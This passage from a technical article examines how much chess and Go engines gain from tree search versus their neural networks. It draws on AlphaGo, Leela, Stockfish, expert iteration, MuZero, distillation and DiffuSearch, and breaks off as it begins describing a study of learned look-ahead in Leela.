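The researchers replied that even 100 nodes are enough for superhuman play, citing the informal rating of about 3000, which is higher than any human has achieved. After talking with them, the player agreed that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with several hundred nodes. Stockfish produced similar inconsistencies when searching many more nodes, 80,000 for a version with a neural network and 4 million for an older version without one.

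The objection is partly right, because more search makes Leela more consistent. In the test that used its recommended moves, quadrupling the number of nodes roughly halved the failures. If that trend continued, increasing the search from 1,600 to 12,000 nodes would still leave more than a third of the failures.

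## A better or worse network under the same search

Researchers can also keep an engine's search the same and change what guides it. They can swap one network for another, replace a hand-written formula with a network, or even use random numbers to score positions.

### AlphaGo's three components

The original AlphaGo had three sources of guidance. A policy network trained on human games suggested moves, and a separate value network estimated who was winning. The engine also ran the fast, partly random playouts that AlphaGo Zero later dropped. It scored each new position by combining the last two:

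V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the playout, and λ is the weight on the playout. The full program used λ = 0.5, which weights v and z equally. Setting λ to 0 removes the playouts, and setting it to 1 removes the value network.

The AlphaGo team played versions of the program with missing components against each other, all with the same thinking time. In versions without the policy network, a simple formula based on small patterns of stones supplied the priors. The full program, with the policy network, value network and playouts, was the strongest. Removing the policy network weakened it most, followed by removing the playouts and then the value network.

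AlphaGo lost more strength without its playouts than without its value network. AlphaGo Zero used no playouts and was far stronger than AlphaGo, but it had a much better value head. A component's measured contribution depends on how good the others are, so the 2016 result doesn't show that playouts are generally worth more than a value network.

The playouts and the value network probably also produced different errors. The fast policy that chose moves in the playouts matched the human expert's move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. A playout is therefore an unreliable test of any single move, but it continues to the end of the game, where the result is exact. The value network evaluates the whole board and can be wrong when a particular sequence of moves decides the game.

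The team also tried policy networks of four sizes in AlphaGo's search, with between 128 and 384 filters per layer. Small improvements in predicting human moves led to large improvements in playing strength. Larger networks predicted better but took longer to evaluate, which left time for fewer simulations.

Silver (2016) reports that, without any search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier Go programs, which ran thousands of random playouts but had no trained network. The full AlphaGo was much stronger than either because it combined its networks with search.

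### Leela's two networks with search

In policy-only play, Leela-CF was 278 points stronger than the older convolutional network, Leela-CNN. Monroe and colleagues also put each network into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. They set the limits by estimating how many simulations Leela-CNN could run in a whole game.

| Simulations per game (Leela-CNN) | Leela-CF wins | Draws | Leela-CF losses | Leela-CF's lead | Lead if draws are ignored |
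|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 846 | 931 | 223 | 112 | 232 |
| 320,000 | 806 | 1,008 | 186 | 111 | 255 |
| 640,000 | 779 | 1,031 | 190 | 105 | 245 |

In a 60-move game, these limits allow about 2,700, 5,300 and 10,700 simulations per move. Each lead has a margin of error of 7 points, so the fall from 112 to 105 could be due to chance. Nearly all of the decline from 278 must therefore happen within the first few thousand simulations.

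The rule that chooses which move to follow suggests why. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the search first examined C on its eighteenth simulation, because C had a prior of only 0.1. If a worse policy head had given C a prior of 0.01 and the rest to A, the search would have reached C at about the thousandth simulation. With the worse network, policy-only play or a search of 400 simulations would never reveal that C was a good move. A search of 2,700 simulations would examine C with either network, but the better one would leave more simulations for analysing it.

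In value-only play, Leela-CF led by 298 points, slightly more than in policy-only play, so the decline doesn't mean that only Leela's policy head had improved. Search seems to make up for some of the weaker network's errors in both heads.

About half of the games with search were draws. Without them, the lead would be 232 to 255 points, much closer to 278. But the policy-only tournament also included draws, so removing them from only one side of the comparison would exaggerate the effect.

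The policy-only ratings came from a tournament between seven agents, whereas the figures with search came from direct matches between two. The policy-only lead is also uncertain by about 54 points if the errors in the two policy-only ratings are independent.

Monroe and colleagues also used different openings for the matches with search. These positions favoured one side, and each engine played both sides. Such openings produce fewer draws, but if one is so unbalanced that the favoured side always wins, each engine wins one game and the better network gains no lead.

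Leela-CF may also search more in the same amount of time, because it needs about 40% fewer operations per evaluation and could run up to 1.6 times as many simulations. If so, part of its lead comes from speed, and the lead would be even smaller with equal simulations.

A gain of about 110 points is still very large for a top engine. Under similar test conditions, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months of development between versions 16 and 17. Leela engines with other Chessformer networks, all weaker than Leela-CF, won three events at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition for chess programs. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of one of them, the 32-engine TCEC Cup 11.

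### Stockfish's change from a formula to a network

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that programmers had written and tuned by hand. It added up points for features such as the pieces on the board, king safety and pawn structure. The developers then introduced a small neural network to score positions and kept the alpha-beta search.

In an informal test that year, one user played a version with an early network against the development version that still used the formula. The network version was 67 points stronger. By the same user's figures, Stockfish had gained 166 points in the about three years between versions 8 and 11, so the network added more than a year's worth of normal progress.

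The engine gained the 67 points even though the network takes longer to evaluate a position than the formula did, so the network's evaluations had to be good enough to make up for a smaller search. Developers had also spent years tuning the formula and the search to work together, an advantage the new network lacked.

Stockfish's later progress is harder to divide between search and network. According to its release notes, version 16 was up to 50 points stronger than version 15 in games between them. Each release usually combines new networks with many changes to the search, and developers often tune the search to suit the new network.

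### Search with random evaluations

In 1994, Beal and Smith tested an evaluation with no chess knowledge by having a chess program search ahead and give random scores to the positions at the ends of its lines. The program still played purposeful chess when it searched deeply enough.

A player with more choices can expect a better best choice, even when positions are scored at random. Suppose each position at the end of the search gets a random score between 0 and 1. The highest of n such scores averages n / (n + 1), and the lowest averages 1 / (n + 1). When the program looks two moves ahead, its opponent picks the lowest score available after each of the program's moves. The program therefore tends to prefer moves that leave the opponent few replies.

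For example, suppose the program has 31 legal moves. Thirty of them leave the opponent 30 replies each, and one gives check and leaves only 3. The check has an average score of 0.25, while each of the other moves has an average score of about 0.03. Some of those 30 moves will score high by chance, but the program will still choose the check about 68% of the time. If it picked a move at random, it would choose the check about 3% of the time.

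A deeper search also includes the program's own later choices. The program then tends to keep its pieces active and restrict the opponent's, because that gives it more moves to choose from. It also tends to favour capturing the opponent's queen, since a queen usually has more moves than any other piece. The random scores thus lead the program towards some of the same goals as a human player, although a check or a capture can easily be a bad move.

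This effect would probably be much weaker in MCTS, because an average of random scores is about 0.5 whether there are 3 moves or 30. MCTS visits high-scoring moves more often, which brings back some of the effect, and Leela's search would still recognise checkmates exactly. But Beal and Smith's result can't be used to estimate how well AlphaZero's search would play with an untrained network.

### Dividing a gain between search and the network

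In a tournament, Ruoss and colleagues rated two networks, each with and without search. The four ratings show how much search adds to a weaker and a stronger network, and how much a stronger network helps with and without search.

| | Policy-only | 400 simulations | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela (T82) | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| Gain from the better network | 515 | 388 | |

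Leela with search is 1,081 points stronger than AlphaZero without search. The share of that gap due to search depends on which change is made first. Adding search to AlphaZero gains 693 points and switching to Leela's better network then gains 388, so search accounts for 64% of the gap. If the network is switched first, that gains 515 points and adding search gains 566, so search accounts for 52%.

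A common solution is to average each component's gain across the two orders. This credits search with (693 + 566) / 2, or about 630 points, and the network with (515 + 388) / 2, or about 452. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among the people who produced it.

The order matters because the two gains overlap. If the gains from adding search and the better network separately to policy-only AlphaZero simply summed, the total would be 693 + 515 = 1,208 points. The actual total is 127 points lower. Averaging the two orders splits this overlap equally, which is a reasonable convention, but the data don't show that an equal split is correct.

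The overlap is probably not a measurement error. If the errors in the four ratings are independent, its margin of error is about 39 points. Draws between the stronger engines could still explain part of the overlap.

The result also depends on what "no search" means. If it means value-only play, search adds 478 or 440 points and the better network adds 426 or 388. The averages are 459 for search and 407 for the network, a nearly even split. A larger search budget would shift the split toward search.

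Some of Leela's lead of 388 points with search may also come from a better search program rather than a better network.

### The choice of starting point

The most important limit on this calculation is that it starts from AlphaZero's rating of 1777, which already includes everything its network learned from 44 million games. The 452 points therefore measure only how much Leela's network improves on AlphaZero's, while the 630 points measure the whole benefit of a 400-simulation search over policy-only play.

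An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an untrained network played at a rating of 300 without search and 500 with 400 simulations. Search would add 200 points to the untrained network and 566 to Leela's, for an average of 383. Training would add 1,992 points without search and 2,358 with it, for an average of 2,175. The network's share of the credit would then be 85%, compared with 42% in the calculation that starts from AlphaZero.

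Both answers are valid. The calculation that starts from AlphaZero is useful for someone who has a good network and wants to know how much a better one would add. Starting from an untrained network comes closer to measuring how much of an engine's total strength comes from learning. The 85% is only an illustration, because nobody has published the two untrained ratings for this tournament.

### Is search worth 1,200 points and a better network 200?

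These distinctions help assess a claim that chess programmers and others debated online in February 2026. The essay *Chess engines do weird stuff* put the difference between a good and a bad model at about 200 Elo points and the value of search at about 1,200. By these estimates, a bad model with search would be far stronger than a good model without it. Developers could then train the good model to copy the output of the bad model's search, a method called distillation.

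The essay's figures of 1,200 points for search and 200 for a better model are each plausible for some engines, but the closest matches come from different engines. Braun's small chess network gained 1,267 points from a search of 1,000 simulations, and Leela-CF's leads over Leela-CNN with and without search average about 194 points. T82 gained only 566 points from search in the tournament, although its search was shorter than Braun's. Without search, T82 led AlphaZero by 515 points, more than twice the essay's figure for a better model.

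The two figures also have different baselines, so they can't show that search matters six times as much as the network. The 1,200 points compare search with no search, while the 200 points compare one trained network with another. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one would give a far larger number for the network, and comparing two reasonable search budgets would give a far smaller one for search.

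A worse network with search can beat a better network without it. AlphaZero with 400 simulations was rated 178 points above policy-only Leela, so it should score about 74% against it. However, AlphaZero's advantage over policy-only Leela-CF is only 96 points, and it has no advantage over value-only Leela-CF. At 400 simulations, AlphaZero is a useful teacher for some of these networks but far from infallible. A longer search would make it a better teacher.

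Early experiments by Monroe and colleagues support the idea that the strength of the engine that produces the training games matters more than the kind of network it uses. They trained some Chessformer networks on games by engines with convolutional networks and others on games by engines with Chessformers, and the two groups were almost equally strong.

Cosmo, who wrote the chess engine Viridithas, published a reply to the essay on 12 February. Among other points, Cosmo disagreed with the essay's suggestion that self-play is needed only once. Cosmo argued that copying an older engine's search eventually stops producing gains, and that developers then have to add search to the new network, generate better games and train again, which is the self-play loop. The essay's writer answered in an online discussion that one run of self-play can get close to the best engines, and that those engines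 now improve slowly enough for the games from that run to remain useful for years.

The Elo formula predicts the same score for any 200-point gap, but a reader in the same discussion objected that a gain from 1000 to 1200 isn't the same as a gain from 2800 to 3000. The objection holds for improvements to an engine. Leela's better network added 515 points in one condition and 388 in the other, so a single number for "a better model" is incomplete without the search budget and the two networks being compared.

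The gain from improving one component of an engine can also be very different from the value of the whole component. In version 13 of Viridithas, a new network added about 24 points, with a margin of error of 9 (Chess Engines Diary, 2024). Four changes to the search added between 2 and 4 points each, or about 12 in total if the gains add up. The new network therefore gained about twice as much as the search changes, although Viridithas would surely lose far more than 24 points without any search.

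The gains from the four search changes are small, and their margins of error are nearly as large. In *Parameters, data, search, and latency in a small chess evaluator*, Alsakka (2026) measured the effects of network size, training data and search separately in one small engine. Two apparent results came only from noise and disappeared when Alsakka repeated the tests with paired comparisons.

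## Search during training

A network that plays without search still uses what it learned from search during training. Braun's small chess network has a rating of 1,658 in policy-only play, but that rating includes the benefit of an estimated 100 billion search simulations used in training.

In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the policy head alone would have chosen A, but the search gave most of its visits to B. If training made the policy head match the search's visit shares, the engine would play B without searching. Removing the search at that point would not change this move, even though the network prefers B only because of an earlier search.

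### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this kind of training expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, which is slow but plays well. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's choices. Each round has three steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
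2. The expert searches each position, and a new apprentice trains on the results.
3. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches in the next round, which makes the expert stronger.

Search finds good moves in one position at a time, and the network generalises from those positions to new ones. The network can learn from search only if search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The speed of improvement depends on the size of this gap and on how much of it the network closes in training.

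AlphaZero uses nearly the same cycle, but its search also chooses the moves in the training games. Search therefore affects both the answers the network learns and the positions it trains on. It also affects the value head, which learns from the results of those games.

Anthony and colleagues measured the first steps of this cycle in Hex on a 9×9 board. Their initial expert was a search with no neural network, which ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions with random playouts. They trained a network on 100,000 of its searches, then added three more batches of 100,000 searches on positions from the network's own games. The extra batches made the network 120 Elo points stronger. The final network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so a single evaluation was about as good as 10,000 simulations.

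With the same number of simulations, a search guided by this network won 97% of its games against the original search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but the slowdown mattered little by comparison, because doubling the original search's simulations gained it only about 42 Elo points, a 56% win rate against its normal version.

The network alone was about as strong as the original search, so removing search from the guided program would lower its rating by roughly 600 points. The remaining strength would seem to come from the network, but it also depended on search, because the network had learned to play entirely by copying one.

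The choice of training target also matters. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict only the expert's chosen move and another to predict the share of search visits each move received, as AlphaZero does. They predicted the chosen move almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 points stronger, with a margin of error of 13. When two moves are nearly equal, their visit shares are similar, so training penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the wrong one. The network can then concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

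### Search in training and search at play

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested the uses of search separately. They worked with MuZero, whose search normally does three jobs:

- It calculates the policy targets, which are the move probabilities that the network learns to predict.
- It chooses the moves during training, which determines the positions that the network learns from.
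- It chooses the moves when the trained system plays.

Ruoss and colleagues removed search from Leela and AlphaZero only at play, so the networks they tested had still been trained with it. Hamrick and colleagues built versions of MuZero that used search for some jobs and not others. The policy head chose the moves when search didn't, and the system calculated the policy targets by looking one step ahead with its learned model when it didn't use a full search.

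They tested these versions on eight tasks. Two were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and a third was Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman that generates new mazes. Researchers think two others, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, depend heavily on planning. The last three involved controlling simulated bodies, such as making a humanoid stand up. On each task, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero. The table gives the median over ten training runs on each task.

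| Version | Full search calculates the policy targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves at play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

None of the three reduced versions searched at play, so the differences between them come entirely from training. Using a full search for the targets added 21.8 percentage points, and using it to choose the training moves added 20.0. If the two gains added up, a system that used search for both jobs in training would score about 88.5%, and search at play would account for only the remaining 11.5 points. This estimate is rough, because medians don't have to add up this way, but it agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search is most useful during learning, both for calculating targets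 and for producing better training data.

The One-Step version still does a little search, because it uses the model to compare actions one step ahead. Its 46.7% is therefore MuZero's score with very little search, and a version with none might score lower.

The result also may not carry over to tournament chess or full-size Go. Most of the eight tasks have no opponent trying to exploit mistakes, and Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that extra search during play added little in Atari games. Hamrick and colleagues also used short searches, with 150 simulations per move in Go, 25 in Sokoban, 10 in Minipacman and 50 in the other tasks. Their full system won 72% of its 9×9 Go games against a program of strong amateur level, so it was far weaker than AlphaGo Zero. A median over eight tasks can also obscure one or two in which search during play matters far more.

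Search during play might be more useful in situations unlike those in training, where the network is less reliable. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by putting trained Minipacman agents in new mazes. Search could make up for small differences from the training mazes if the learned model was good enough, but it didn't produce strong play in very different mazes.

### Which positions the network learns from

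The 20-point gain from choosing training moves by search shows that the choice of positions matters, even when the targets are calculated the same way. A weak player may seldom reach the later stages of a game or puzzle, so it gets little practice there. Search helps it get further.

This seems to conflict with Miłosz and colleagues' argument about Leela that a network meant to play without search should train on positions from searchless games. Anthony and colleagues give a similar reason for taking positions from the apprentice's own games. The two findings may apply at different stages. Early in training, search leads to useful positions that the network would miss, whereas a strong network can already reach them and may gain more from training on its own mistakes. The 120-point gain in the Hex experiment can't settle the question, because the extra batches also quadrupled the training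 data.

The randomness that gives AlphaZero's training games their variety also makes the engine play worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposes a different search for these games. After a few visits to one of the opponent's positions, the search stops updating how often it tries each reply, so it keeps allowing for a short-sighted opponent's mistakes. With a limit of five visits, about half the games had a winner. Joshi estimates that play under suitable training conditions is up to 70 points stronger than with the usual search, and projects from these results that training would need hundreds of thousands of games instead of tens of millions.

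### How much search training needs

Training may work with much shallower searches than strong play needs. Hamrick and colleagues limited how far ahead MuZero could search during training, then tested the resulting policy without search. Searching just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in 9×9 Go. Simple searches were as good as more complex ones except in the tasks that required the hardest reasoning.

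One likely reason is that training repeats the search many times. Suppose the value head learns to predict the result of a two-move search. The next two-move search uses those improved values to evaluate its final positions, so it draws on information from up to four moves ahead. Further rounds extend this distance without making any single search deeper. Errors in the network limit the process, but a training search only has to improve on the current network, while a match search has to find the best move it can.

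With very few simulations, the visit shares also become a poor training target. In the earlier example, C received no visits in five simulations. A network that copied those shares exactly would learn never to play C, even if C were the best move. It would also give C a prior of zero in later searches, which would make the mistake harder to correct. The random noise that AlphaZero adds to its priors in training reduces this risk. Hamrick and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the policy targets differently when they varied the number of simulations.

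Braun's experiments show that it is hard to reduce search when training a chess network. The final training run began with 300 simulations per move and increased this in stages to 800. In a test with a fixed network, a 600-simulation search chose the same move as a 10,000-simulation search in only 72.4% of positions. Longer searches would have given better training targets, but fewer of them in the same time.

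Braun first tried a method from KataGo, which runs short searches on most moves and full searches on a random minority. Only the full searches provide the main policy targets, and the short ones help finish games quickly. In Braun's version, a quarter of the moves received 600 simulations and the rest received 150. The short searches used 43% of the simulations but provided none of those targets. Braun dropped the method and suggests that it suits Go better, because Go games are long and their results take a lot of computation to obtain.

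Another system predicted which positions needed more search and gave them more simulations. On average, this brought its move probabilities closer to those of a very deep search, by about as much as 18% more simulations would have. But networks trained this way were about 60 to 100 points weaker than comparable networks trained with equal searches. More than a third of positions had received only about 36% of the normal number of simulations, and almost 9% had received an eighth.

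Braun suggests as an explanation that short searches in easy positions mostly repeated the network's own priors. Training targets from such searches can be accurate but teach the network little new. This matches Anthony and colleagues' account, in which the apprentice (the network) learns from the difference between its own choices and those of the expert (the search). The accuracy of the targets is therefore not always a good measure of how much search helps training.

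A third system stopped searches early when more simulations seemed unlikely to help. At its most aggressive setting, it skipped about 14% of the search work. Any effect on playing strength was too small to distinguish from chance. The system saved little time, because most of the skipped search would have run while the computer was busy training the network.

Networks can learn without search during training. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that search-based expert iteration produced a stronger player than REINFORCE, a method that makes a network more likely to repeat moves from games it won. But AlphaStar reached a very high level in StarCraft II without tree search, so search in training isn't essential for every game. Miłosz and colleagues' Leela network kept its strength through a short period of searchless self-play, though it had already learned from search before that period began.

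### Learning from Stockfish

A network can also learn from an engine that works very differently. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a form of distillation. They took 10 million games from Lichess and removed most repeated positions, which left about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion evaluations. This would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

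Stockfish reports a lead in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this to a chance of winning with the formula

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn counts as a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns as 75%. The networks learned to predict this chance for each legal move.

The three main networks had 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. They reached tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299, while the version of Stockfish that produced the training data reached 2711. At a gap of 412 rating points, the largest network should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Part of the gap may come from the fact that Stockfish, unlike the network, has access to the earlier moves of the game and can avoid repeating a position.

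Memorised answers can't explain the networks' strength. Only 14.7% of the positions in the ordinary test also appeared in the training data, mostly from the opening, and only 1.33% of those in the puzzles did. The networks had to generalise to new positions, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that they had learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But accurate predictions alone can't show whether a network does anything like a search to produce them.

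Unlike the Hex network, the largest transformer didn't match its teacher. The Hex teacher judged positions by random playouts, so it was probably much easier to match than Stockfish. It is therefore risky to generalize from either experiment about how much of a search a network can absorb.

### What the network should copy

Ruoss and colleagues tried three training targets on a smaller scale, using networks with 9 million parameters:

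- Action values give the chance of winning after a particular move, as in the main experiment.
- State values give the chance of winning from a position, for use in value-only play.
- Best moves give only Stockfish's top choice, for use in policy-only play.

The first comparison trained the networks on the same set of games, and the second used 40 million examples for each target. The table gives each rating relative to the network that learned best moves.

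| Training target | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 0 | 0 |

The ratings have margins of error between 22 and 31 points. Among networks trained on the same games, those trained on action values did best by a wide margin, but each position had about 29 action values and only one state value. The difference disappeared once every network had the same number of examples, so most of the advantage came from having more data.

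The network that learned best moves was still about 250 points weaker with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a best move doesn't show whether the other moves were almost as good or terrible. They suspect training on probabilities for all the moves would remove much of the gap. The gain from visit shares in Hex supports this, although it was only 50 points.

However, the networks didn't use equal amounts of computation to choose a move. The other two networks made about 30 evaluations per move, and the state-value player also looked one move ahead. Leela gained 126 points from a similar change, from policy-only to value-only play with the same network, so some of the 250 points may come from the extra computation. Each best-move example also took about 29 times as much of Stockfish's time as a state value, because finding the best move meant evaluating all the legal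 moves.

### Depth and the strength of the teacher

A tree search works in steps, and a network might work similarly, with each layer carrying out one step. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether more layers helped by training networks with 2 to 32 layers but the same total number of parameters. The last column gives the share of test positions in which the network chose Stockfish's best move.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Best move chosen |
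|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Adding layers stopped helping at about 16 layers. The test had only 1,000 puzzles, so the differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers could be due to chance. The poor result with four layers also suggests that one training run can go much worse than another. Because the total size stayed fixed, the deeper networks had narrower layers, which could have cancelled some of the benefit of depth. In the main experiment, the 270-million-parameter network had the same width as the 136-million-parameter one but twice as many layers, and it was 40 points stronger.

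They also varied how long Stockfish searched each move when it labelled the data. Networks trained on evaluations lasting 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles. Searching ten times as long made no measurable difference. These networks had 9 million parameters and trained on a tenth of the games, so they probably couldn't learn everything in even the 50-millisecond evaluations. A larger network with more data might benefit from longer searches.

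The choice of positions had a much bigger effect. Removing repeated positions made openings rarer in the training data than they are in real games. When the researchers restored the original frequencies, the puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, even though the quality of the teacher's answers was the same. Puzzles rarely resemble common openings, so this test may exaggerate the harm.

### When the student surpasses its teacher

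Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF on games that another Leela network, with 100 million parameters, played against itself in an April 2024 run, searching 600 nodes per move. They used only games played after that network's strength had levelled off. Leela-CF learned from this fixed collection and played no training games of its own, which avoided the part of AlphaZero's method that takes the most computation.

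Leela-CF surpassed the network that had produced the games, while the student in DeepMind's experiment remained well below its teacher. These results don't conflict, because Monroe and colleagues compared one network to another, whereas Ruoss and colleagues compared a network without search to Stockfish with search. Leela-CF's policy head alone is unlikely to beat the older network's 600-node search, since Leela's T82 with a search of 400 simulations was rated 484 points above policy-only Leela-CF.

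A student can surpass the teacher's network because it learns from the teacher's search, which plays much better than the network alone. Each round of expert iteration improves the network in the same way. Leela-CF was also nearly twice as large as the older network, so it may have learned more from the same games. Without a test of a student the same size as the teacher, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from the larger network.

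Monroe and colleagues got equal results from convolutional and Chessformer teachers, which suggests that the teacher's type of network matters little. They conclude that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more, but showing this would require comparing teachers of clearly different strength. Ruoss and colleagues came close to this when they varied Stockfish's thinking time, and they found no effect on their small networks. That finding is compatible with Monroe and colleagues' conclusion if a stronger teacher helps only students that are large enough to learn from it.

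### Training a network to predict future positions

The networks above learn the result of a search but not the moves the search examined. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* describes DiffuSearch, a chess network with only about 7 million parameters that also learns to predict future positions and moves. Each training example contains a position, Stockfish's best move, and the next three positions with Stockfish's best move in each.

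DiffuSearch generates this sequence by discrete diffusion. During training, the program hides parts of the sequence, and the network learns to fill them in. At play, the network receives the current position, with the next move and everything after it hidden, and fills in all the hidden parts at once. The program keeps the parts with the highest probabilities, hides the rest and runs the network again, normally for 20 steps. It then plays the first move in the completed sequence. The choice of that move can therefore depend on the network's predictions of later positions, and those predictions can change along with the move from step to step.

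The researchers compared DiffuSearch with transformers of the same basic design in tournaments with 400 games between each pair of players.

| Player | Trained on 10,000 games | Trained on 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Best-move network, no search | 1075 | 1467 |
| The same network with a value network and 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| Action-value network | 1294 | 1521 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

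With the smaller training set, DiffuSearch was 653 points stronger than the searchless best-move network and 542 points stronger than the player that used MCTS. With the larger set, it was 528 and 526 points stronger, respectively.

DiffuSearch's win over MCTS is much less impressive than it looks, because MCTS hardly helped the network it was paired with. It added 111 points with the smaller training set and 2 with the larger, whereas Braun's network gained 798 points from 100 simulations. The value network was probably the problem. Trained on 100,000 games, it was rated only 1078 in value-only play, 389 points below the best-move network it was supposed to improve. More simulations can't help much when the evaluations are that poor, and the player stopped improving after about 50. DiffuSearch has therefore beaten a weak search, and an engine like Leela would be a much harder test.

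DiffuSearch seems to learn efficiently from small amounts of data. It finished 694 rating points below Stockfish after training on 100,000 games. DeepMind's 9-million-parameter network finished 686 points below the same version after training on 10 million games. The ratings come from different tournaments, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable. DiffuSearch also went through its data up to 200 times and learned from several positions in each example.

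### Why predicting the future helped

To find out what the network gained from its predictions, the researchers changed the future positions and moves in the training data. They then measured how often the network chose Stockfish's best move.

| Future in the training data | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
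| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Random moves gave 90% of the improvement as long as the positions that followed them were correct. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how moves change the board rather than from copying the good moves that Stockfish's search had found. When the network predicted future moves without the positions between them, its accuracy fell to 15.1%, lower than when it predicted no future moves or positions.

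This leaves two explanations for the gain. The network may use its predicted positions during play to check the consequences of a move, as a search does. Or practice at predicting positions may simply teach it more about chess, which would help even if it ignored the predictions during play. Taking more diffusion steps during play improved accuracy only modestly, so repeatedly revising the predictions probably accounts for a small part of the gain. Additional layers helped more. DiffuSearch was worse than the searchless network with one layer of attention but better with two.

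The training method also mattered. An ordinary transformer trained on the same sequences from left to right chose the best move 27.4% of the time, compared with 41.3% for DiffuSearch. The transformer had to choose its next move before predicting what would follow, so its predictions couldn't influence that choice. The gap is consistent with DiffuSearch using its predictions, though the two networks also learned in different ways.

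The predictions become less reliable further ahead. In the network trained on 10,000 games, the first move was almost always legal, but only about half the moves three steps later were legal. A random choice from all the moves the network can represent would be legal about 1.6% of the time. With more training games, over 90% of the predicted positions were valid and followed correctly from the previous move. An ordinary search applies the rules exactly, so its positions are correct at any depth.

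The researchers trained versions of DiffuSearch that predicted up to seven steps ahead. Predicting a longer sequence improved accuracy and added little to the time per move. All the versions learned from Stockfish's choices, so DiffuSearch replaces tree search during play but still depends on it for training. The researchers suggest combining DiffuSearch with self-play in future work.

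## Look-ahead inside the network

DiffuSearch learned to predict future positions because its training examples contained them. Leela's examples contain only a position, the search's visit shares and the game's result. Its network may have learned to represent future moves anyway, since that would help it match the results of a search. If so, policy-only play still involves some look-ahead, even though the program never generates a future position.

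### Patterns, look-ahead and search

Erik Jenner and five colleagues investigated this question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black can only capture it with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Leela's policy head finds the knight move in one evaluation, and it could do so in at least three ways:

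- **Stored patterns.** The network has learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when the black king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It may also have learned exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check.
- **Look-ahead along one line.** The network represents the rook move to h4 as its likely next move and chooses the knight move partly for that reason.
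- **General search.** The network works through several continuations, evaluates them and picks the first move of the best one. This procedure would also work in positions unlike any in its training.

The boundary between pattern recognition and search is not sharp. A pattern can be as narrow as one knight move on specific squares, or broad enough to cover every rook checkmate that a bishop could block. In online discussions of the study, Jenner described a range from a literal look-up table to a brute-force search with no chess knowledge, and placed Leela far from both ends.

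The table shows what each explanation predicts in four kinds of test.

| Test | Stored patterns | One expected line | General search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read a future move from the network's internal numbers | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Disturbing the information about a future move changes the first move | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Disturbing one winning line makes the network switch to another | Possible | Not expected | Yes |
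| The network solves a type of combination that was missing from its training | No | Yes, if the line is short | Yes |

A network that uses stored patterns can pass the first two tests because the pattern in the example works only if the rook can reach h4. The network therefore needs information about h4 even if it doesn't represent the rook move as a future event. The last test best distinguishes the explanations, but it requires control over the training data.

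### How the puzzles were selected

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's T82 network. They first trained it further so that it needed only the current position instead of the last eight. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so in the example the knight check is the first move, the capture the second and the rook checkmate the third.

They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions had at least three moves, and used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters to discard the easy ones. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

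- The tiny network gave no more than a 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the solution.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there was one clear continuation.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set. The researchers chose these thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and didn't adjust them to improve later results. However, Jenner's account of the project says that their early experiments on ordinary puzzles gave noisy results, often with small effects, and that removing the easy puzzles immediately made them cleaner.

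### Swapping activations between positions

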